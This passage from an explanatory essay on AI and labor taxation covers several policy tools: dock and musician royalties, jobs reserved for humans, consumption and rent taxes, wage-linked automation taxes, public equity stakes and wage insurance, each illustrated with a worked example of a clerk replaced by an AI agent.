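On the docks, there is a shortcut for "minor technology", meaning technology that doesn't change staffing or job functions or reduce hours. A tax office would need a similar definition of a tool. The definition works on the docks because a representative of each side has to agree that the technology is minor before the employer spends any money.

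If an independent auditor finds that a terminal has broken these rules, the terminal owes $10,000 a day, and dockworkers may stop work if it refuses to admit the violation. The union also cares how many jobs technology has created, but the auditors have no method yet for checking this, and the two sides only reaffirm a commitment to develop one.

### Paying workers to accept machines

The daily fine goes into a fund that dates from an earlier dispute about machines. In 1960 shipping companies were starting to use containers, which factories and warehouses could pack far from the port, so dockworkers no longer handled each box and sack. An arbitration board in New York ordered a royalty on cargo in containers that people outside the union had packed or unpacked away from the pier.

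| Type of ship | Royalty per ton, 1960 |
|---|---|
| Conventional | $0.35 |
| Partly converted for containers | $0.70 |
| More than two hatches, or more than 40% of cargo space, fitted for containers | $1.00 |

The board let either side ask for a new rate if the effect of containers on jobs changed substantially. But the royalty is still $1 a ton for full container ships, although American prices have risen roughly elevenfold. The parties added similar royalties in 1971 and 1977, so the three now total $45 for a container with 15 tons of cargo. Two of them supplement dockworkers' wages and the third pays for health care.

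Most of the work of loading cargo by hand disappeared despite the royalty. The royalty gave the remaining dockworkers a growing share of the gains, because it depends on cargo rather than jobs, but it gives nothing to people who never got a job on the docks. Labor Notes reports that the new contract ends a limit on the tonnage that counts toward the royalty, which could bring each worker at the busier ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year.

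Musicians had won a similar payment in the 1940s. Radio stations, jukeboxes and sound films were replacing live bands, and in August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records. By November 1944 the large record companies had agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to 5 cents on the most expensive. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts. In 1947 Congress restricted employers' payments to unions, and after a second recording ban the union and the companies moved the money to a fund under an independent trustee. The concerts gave many musicians occasional work but didn't bring back steady jobs in theaters and at radio stations.

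In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, West Coast dockworkers let employers introduce almost any labor-saving method. In return, employers paid a fixed sum of about $29 million over five and a half years and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. The money paid for early retirement and a guarantee of earnings. The sum didn't depend on tonnage or the number of jobs lost, so neither side had to measure them. Cargo grew, but the workforce shrank, mainly because employers didn't replace everyone who retired. The West Coast now has the only fully autonomous cranes in American ports, according to Labor Notes, and at a terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and cranes have replaced the operators entirely.

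### Jobs reserved for humans

Bill Gates, who also wants the payroll-equivalent tax on robots, suggested in August 2026 that governments should bar machines from some jobs entirely. He calls these jobs "Human Reserved" and compares them to nature reserves, which a society could develop but chooses not to.

Bill Gates gives two reasons for reserving a job for people, according to ThePrint. Replacing the workers might cause severe economic disruption, or the work might have a human quality that technology should not replace. These reasons lead to different rules. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates describes permanent protection for work such as childcare and jury service, and temporary protection for people who can't realistically change careers, such as factory workers near retirement. In education and health care, he would protect the profession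 but let its members use AI, which is roughly what Illinois did for therapists. He also expects countries to choose differently. One might want people always to care for the elderly, while another with too few workers might accept robots (The News International's *Here's what Bill Gates means by 'Robot Tax'* (2026)).

Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs at first, and that he couldn't get the number any higher. In the United States that would be about 65 million jobs.

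The main objection is that reserving a job protects the people who already have it and makes customers pay for it. Lawrence Summers called Gates's 2017 robot tax proposal "protectionism against progress", as Pringle recalls. The charge fits a reserved job better than a tax, since a customer can pay a tax and still use the machine.

At illustrative prices, weekly therapy at $150 a session costs $7,800 a year, while an AI service at $20 a month costs $240. A ban on AI therapy is a good rule if the AI gives dangerous advice, which is the worry behind the Illinois law. But if a future AI were as safe and effective as a therapist, the ban would mostly transfer money from clients to therapists, and people who couldn't afford a therapist would go without. Whether to reserve a job for humans therefore depends on why people want a human to do it. People want human jurors for reasons that have little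 to do with the quality of the verdict, so better AI wouldn't change the case for them. Most bookkeeping customers just want accurate books, so better AI would weaken the case for requiring a human bookkeeper.

Port employers similarly complain that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). Importers and exporters bear the cost of slower ports but have no vote on the contract.

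The temporary form is easier to defend. If the law protected a 58-year-old machine operator until retirement at 67, the cost to customers would end after nine years. The robot tax of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles follows the same logic, falling to zero once the workers who couldn't switch occupations have retired. The West Coast employers' promise to registered dockworkers worked in a similar way. None of these arrangements helps young people who want to enter the trade.

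Axios also raises practical questions, including who would choose the jobs, how to stop cheating, and what to do about foreign competitors that automate. Foreign competition matters less for Gates's own examples than for office work, because a company in Ohio can easily use a bookkeeping agent in Manila, while a parent in Ohio can't use a childcare robot there.

### Why the line holds inside one occupation

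These rules have an advantage over the taxes because each applies to something people can count. A film has a set number of roles, a yard has a set number of cranes, and a therapy session has one therapist. A terminal can't turn one crane into fifty at no cost, as a firm can with an AI accounts agent.

People on the spot also know the work and have a reason to report a breach of the rules. A writer who receives a generic draft will ask where it came from, because the answer could be worth $60,000 to the writer. Dockworkers can see an unattended crane. A tax inspector who visited once a year would notice much less and couldn't tell whether an unusual arrangement was cheating or the result of a slow afternoon.

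Vague terms also do less damage in a union contract than in a law. "Significant additional value" would be a poor basis for taxing a million firms, but a union and a few studios can argue about its meaning one film at a time, before an arbitrator who builds up experience. They can also rewrite the term when the contract expires in 2030, whereas a legislature would find it hard to revisit a list of tasks for every occupation every four years.

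But each rule has a boundary, and employers can move work across it.

| Rule | What a breach looks like | Who isn't protected |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | AI gives a client advice | Billing and records staff; therapists a clinic no longer needs once AI does the paperwork |
| Writers' contract | A studio pays a rewrite fee for fixing an AI script | Writers a studio doesn't hire because others write faster |
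| Film and television actors' contract | A synthetic performer plays an ordinary human role | Actors in nonunion productions |
| East and Gulf coast dock contract | A new yard crane has no operator at a busy time | Future dockworkers; people who work at competing ports outside the contract |

Competition from outside the contract has already weakened one of these deals. Carriers using ILA workers owed $5.10 a ton in royalties and related charges, and some were struggling to compete on Caribbean routes. From January 2015, the union and the employers cut the charge to 55 cents a ton for cargo between the Caribbean and certain southern ports. Bookkeeping is much easier to move than a port, so a union of bookkeepers would face much stronger competition of this kind.

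Most workers couldn't begin such a negotiation. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union. Accounts clerks, for example, don't need a license, so the state can't use licensing to limit who does the work. They also work in nearly every industry, so they have no single group of employers to bargain with.

Clerks at one large company could still copy the dockworkers by asking for one clerk per 4,300 invoices a month, whatever software the company uses. This would protect their jobs if the agents improved, but it would also fix their productivity at today's level, and the company could send the invoices to an outside bookkeeper. A new accounting company with three employees and forty agents would have no clerks to make the demand.

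## Taxes that do not need the distinction

Accounts clerks have no contract that reserves invoices for people, and any tax on replacing them would first have to identify when that has happened. Some economists would instead tax consumer spending or exceptional company profits, so the government would not have to determine whether a clerk or an AI agent matched the invoices.

### Taxing what people buy

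Most rich countries already have such a tax, the value-added tax (VAT). Each business adds VAT to its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its own purchases, and sends the difference to the government. Suppose a bakery chain sells $1 million of bread a year under a 10% VAT and replaces its $60,000 clerk with the $25,000 agent. (The table leaves out flour and everything else the bakery buys.)

| | With the clerk | With the agent |
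|---|---|---|
| VAT that customers pay on bread | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| VAT that the bakery paid on the agent and subtracts | none | $2,500 |
| VAT that the bakery sends to the government | $100,000 | $97,500 |
| VAT that the vendor sends to the government | none | $2,500 |
| Total | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The government collects the same VAT whether a clerk or software keeps the bakery's accounts, but it loses $9,180 in payroll tax if the bakery replaces the clerk. If the bakery cuts its prices, it collects less VAT on bread, but customers pay VAT on whatever they buy with the savings. VAT doesn't affect the bakery's choice either, because the bakery gets back the $2,500 it pays.

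*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the fullest argument for relying on consumption taxes. A 20% tax on wages and a 25% consumption tax both leave a clerk who earns $60,000 with $48,000 of goods. But someone who lives on $60,000 a year of inherited savings pays nothing under the wage tax and $12,000 under the consumption tax. A consumption tax therefore works like a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it keeps raising money as income shifts from workers to owners.

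Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax to a tax on capital income, which discourages saving and so reduces investment. They prove that in their model a government could replace any capital income tax with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. They assume that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes. Neither assumption holds for a clerk who can't get a loan and whose skills AI has just made less valuable.

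The rate would also have to be high. By Korinek and Lockwood's rough estimate, raising all American tax revenue, about 25% of GDP, from consumption alone would take a tax of 37.5%. At that rate people would have strong reasons to avoid the tax by paying in cash or doing more for themselves. A flat consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from people who spend everything they earn than from people who save. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this with an equal payment to everyone, or by taxing each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with spending.

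In the model in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026), the best response to better machines is usually to cut taxes on consumption and on unskilled wages. The best consumption tax rises only when machines can easily replace unskilled workers. So the choice between taxes may still depend on how far machines replace people across the whole economy, though not at each firm.

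### The most that a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood also work out how much a government could raise from wages if it cared about nothing else. Let α be capital's share of national income, so that labor's share is 1 − α, and let ε measure how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax pay. At a tax rate τ, hours are proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. Output depends on hours raised to the power 1 − α, so revenue is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue peaks at

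τ* = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

and multiplying this rate by labor's share gives the largest possible revenue as a share of GDP:

R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

The table uses ε = 0.5, a common assumption.

| Capital's share of income | Revenue-maximizing tax on wages | Largest possible revenue, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 54.8% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

No government would want a 77% tax on all wages, so these are ceilings, not targets. But at a capital share of 90%, even the ceiling is far below the 25% of GDP that American governments now collect. A different value of ε would hardly change that, since doubling it only lowers the last figure to 9.1%.

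Labor's share of GDP can fall without workers earning less if GDP grows enough. The middle row matches an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, discussed in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026). In it, labor's share falls from 60% to 45.2% by 2030, but GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Since 0.452 × 1.324 is almost exactly 0.60, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. At today's rates, taxes on wages would raise about as much too, provided the wages went to similar people. If fewer people earned the same total, income tax would bring in more and Social Security tax less, because Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's annual pay.

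### Personal chatbots and business agents

Korinek and Lockwood accept some taxes on AI, but only on AI services that consumers buy for themselves. Such a tax would apply to someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot to plan meals, but not to a bakery that subscribes to an AI agent to do its accounts. They oppose taxes on robots and computing hardware for now because these taxes discourage investment that makes the economy more productive.

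Taxing business purchases also causes tax to pile up. Suppose an AI vendor sells $100 of tokens to a bookkeeping company, which charges a bakery $200, and the bakery sells $1,000 of bread. A 10% tax on the bread alone raises $100. A 10% tax on every sale raises $130, and the bakery could save $20 in tax by doing its own bookkeeping. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to AI input taxes because the final burden depends on how many stages a product goes through, so firms gain by reorganizing instead of by working efficiently.

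Vendors don't always know whether a customer is using a chatbot for work. Under a VAT they don't need to, because they charge every customer the tax and businesses reclaim it. A freelance designer might reclaim the VAT on a chatbot that mostly helps with the children's homework, but tax offices already deal with the same problem for phones and cars.

This approach suits AI companies, which sell mostly to businesses, and Korinek has ties to one. He disclosed in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that he held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and by September he was working on the company's economics team. But the argument against taxing business inputs goes back to a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees.

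### Ordinary and exceptional profits

Korinek and Lockwood would treat profits differently depending on whether investors needed them as an incentive. The normal return is the least that would persuade someone to invest, and anything above it is rent. Suppose a vendor will spend $1 million on servers only if it expects to keep at least $80,000 a year. If it expects to earn exactly that, a 50% profits tax would leave it with $40,000, so it would not buy the servers. If it expects to earn $300,000 because it has no serious rivals, the government could take half of the $220,000 of rent and the vendor would still invest.

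This tax falls on companies that make a lot of money from AI, and no one has to count agents or clerks to collect it. But like the ordinary corporate tax, it would raise little if competition drove vendors to sell at cost.

In principle, the government can tax only rent by letting companies deduct the whole cost of an investment at once and not letting them deduct interest. American law now allows the immediate deduction for equipment, but it still lets companies deduct interest.

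It is harder to tell rent from a reward for risk. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and one returns $110 million, so the investors make 10% overall. The winner appears to have almost $100 million of rent, but a 50% tax on it would turn the investors' $10 million gain into a loss of about $40 million. To avoid this, the government would have to pay half the cost of the nine failures.

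A tax only on AI rents would bring back the problem of defining automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large companies with substantial income from AI software, data centers or other automation. It would take effect automatically on signs such as a falling labor share, and the money would go to people in exposed occupations. The paper acknowledges that the government would first need a measurable base of AI rents.

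### A tax that follows wages

All of these proposals set a rate without knowing whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly complement them. Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, think any fixed rate is a gamble. They extended a leading economic model of automation and compared policies in both cases. An AI tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI complements them instead, because the tax holds back technology that would have raised their pay. A policy designed for AI that complements workers also does badly if AI replaces them.

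Their alternative is to tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this one improved welfare in both worlds. They also think it could appeal to both sides in politics, because people who expect AI to destroy jobs would expect a tax, while people who expect AI to raise wages would expect a subsidy.

Under the reform, Congress would first equalize the tax rates on labor and capital, which the MIT Stone Center puts at 25.5% and 5%. It would then create a national sales tax on AI use, and an independent labor-market body would tie the rate to changes in real wages or to unemployment caused by AI. If the rate were twice the percentage fall in wages, for example, a 1% fall would add $500 to the price of the $25,000 agent, and a 1% rise would take $500 off. H.R. 10044 also links its tax rate to unemployment, but that rate never drops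 below zero.

The rule makes attribution easier, because the body would need one national estimate instead of a judgment about every firm. But wages move for many reasons besides AI. American real wages fell in 2021 and 2022 because prices rose faster than pay, so the rule would have taxed automation for a fall that AI had not caused. In April 2020 average hourly pay jumped because the pandemic had put millions of low-paid people out of work, so the rule would have subsidized automation during mass layoffs.

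AI could also raise average pay without anyone getting a raise. If a company employs 50 clerks at $60,000 and 50 managers at $120,000, average pay is $90,000. If it dismisses 25 clerks, average pay rises to $100,000. Statisticians can avoid this distortion by tracking the same people's wages over time, but they can't do this for dismissed clerks who have no wages.

An average can also hide opposite changes among different groups. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model with one group of workers whom AI can replace and another whose work it complements. As AI improves, total pay can rise while the first group loses, and the tax needed to protect that group changes over time. Under Choi and Connell's rule, the rise in total pay would lead to a subsidy unless the body tracked each group separately.

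Using unemployment caused by AI as the signal would avoid some of these mistakes, but the body would have to determine how much unemployment AI causes, and the Stanford and Danish studies disagree on that. Software companies would deny that their products were AI when the rate was positive and claim that they were when it was negative, to get the subsidy. Two related companies could also sell each other AI services and collect the subsidy on every sale.

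### Payroll taxes, capital taxes and public shares

Governments could also make workers cheaper to employ. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. The clerk would cost the firm between $55,410 and $60,000 instead of $64,590, depending on how much of the saving went to the clerk. The firm might then keep the clerk if an agent cost $58,000, but not if it cost $25,000.

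Abolishing payroll taxes would cost the government $1,826 billion a year, nearly a third of federal revenue. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so replacing the money would take a consumption tax of nearly 9% with no exemptions. Retirees, who pay little or no payroll tax, would pay part of the new tax, though Social Security benefits rise with prices. Dynan and colleagues warn that paying for Social Security and Medicare from general taxes would weaken people's sense that they earned these benefits through work. Congress could limit the cost by exempting only the first part of each worker's pay.

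Higher taxes on capital income would reach the owners who gain most from automation. For example, someone who inherits AI shares that cost $1 million and are now worth $50 million owes no income tax on the $49 million gain, though the estate tax may apply. Congress could end this exemption without defining AI. However, taxing capital more reduces saving and investment, and investors can move their money abroad unless other countries raise their taxes too. The Cato Institute argues that workers pay much of the cost through lower investment and lower wages.

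A government could instead own part of the companies. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has suggested that AI-driven unemployment might call for sharing equity. Dynan and colleagues see several advantages over a tax. A later Congress would find it harder to sell the shares than to cut a tax rate. If a company used clever accounting to reduce its taxes, the public would benefit as a shareholder. The shares could also gain value while a company had no profits to tax.

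Public ownership has drawbacks as well. If the government borrows to buy shares, it gains only if they return more than the interest on its debt. If it buys only publicly traded shares, it may miss the years when AI companies grow fastest. A government that both regulates and owns an AI company would also lose money when it enforced a rule that hurt the company's profits.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect AI companies' customers to slash payrolls while the companies' shareholders collect the profits. They have proposed that generative AI companies make a one-time tax payment in shares. A review on TaxProf Blog (2025) noted that they recognize that the term "AI firm" is ambiguous and suggested that they specify which firms would be eligible. A fund that owned shares in every large company would avoid that question. Unlike a fund limited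 to AI vendors, it would also gain when an insurer or a bank saved money by using agents.

### Whether existing taxes would be enough

Skeptics such as Holtz-Eakin would say that even these changes are premature, because governments can keep taxing income and consumption whether people or machines do the work. The Tax Foundation's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, by Muresianu, argues for reforms that would be useful whatever AI does, such as relying more on consumption taxes and improving unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* calls consumption and profit taxes moderate options but concludes that it is too soon to choose.

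Dynan and colleagues tested something close to this view by projecting the federal budget over 30 years. In their harshest scenario, productivity grows a percentage point a year faster than expected, unemployment rises by 2 points, the share of adults in the labor force falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt is still 49% of GDP lower than in the official projection. It would have been 94% of GDP lower if workers had shared the gains and paid tax at their higher rates.

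This supports the skeptics less than it seems. In a milder scenario, where debt falls by 39% of GDP, Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 of those points to spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only 2 to higher revenue relative to GDP. For example, retirees' benefits would fall behind workers' incomes. If Congress kept spending in line with GDP, as it usually has outside the largest benefit programs, much of the improvement would disappear.

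In Europe, too, the effect on the deficit depends on spending. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a European Union in which automation raises output by 12% and tax rates stay the same. If public services such as schools and hospitals grow as much as people want, the deficit worsens by nearly 1% of the economy, because income moves to lightly taxed capital. If governments provide the same services as before, the deficit improves by 1.5%. Services could grow by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

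Wages rise in this model while public finances get worse, so Choi and Connell's rule would subsidize automation during that period. Foreign ownership makes the problem worse. A Greek clerk spends wages in Greece and pays Greek VAT, but the shareholders of an American AI vendor mostly spend their dividends elsewhere. A country that imports its AI agents may therefore find a consumption tax less reliable than the United States would.

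### What happens to the clerk

General taxes barely change the firm's decision about whether to automate. A VAT costs the bakery the same whether or not it keeps the clerk. A 21% profits tax takes about $8,300 of the $39,590 the bakery saves by switching, so switching is still profitable. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, shares for workers and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) would not stop firms from automating too much either.

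Other economists think the loss of influence over firms matters. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a tax on labor-replacing technology can push inventors toward tools that help workers, and that this is valuable where redistribution is costly. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. But *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), the July version of Nakatani and Miyamoto's paper, finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case.

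General taxes also don't direct money to the people who lost their jobs, so the government would have to do that through its spending. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. It would pay the dismissed clerk the same amount as the manager who dismissed them.

Wage insurance is better targeted. Until 2022, a federal program paid some workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages, for up to two years. Under that formula, a 52-year-old clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 to $50,000 would receive $5,000 a year. But officials had to establish that trade had caused the job loss, and Dynan and colleagues expect it to be especially hard to establish that AI caused one.

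One proposal is to offer wage insurance to everyone who is laid off, or to base eligibility on signs of lasting change, such as mass layoffs or falling employment in an occupation. Accounting clerks would probably qualify because of falling employment, since half a million of their jobs had disappeared by 2018. A graduate who never got a first job as a clerk would receive nothing, because wage insurance pays according to previous earnings.
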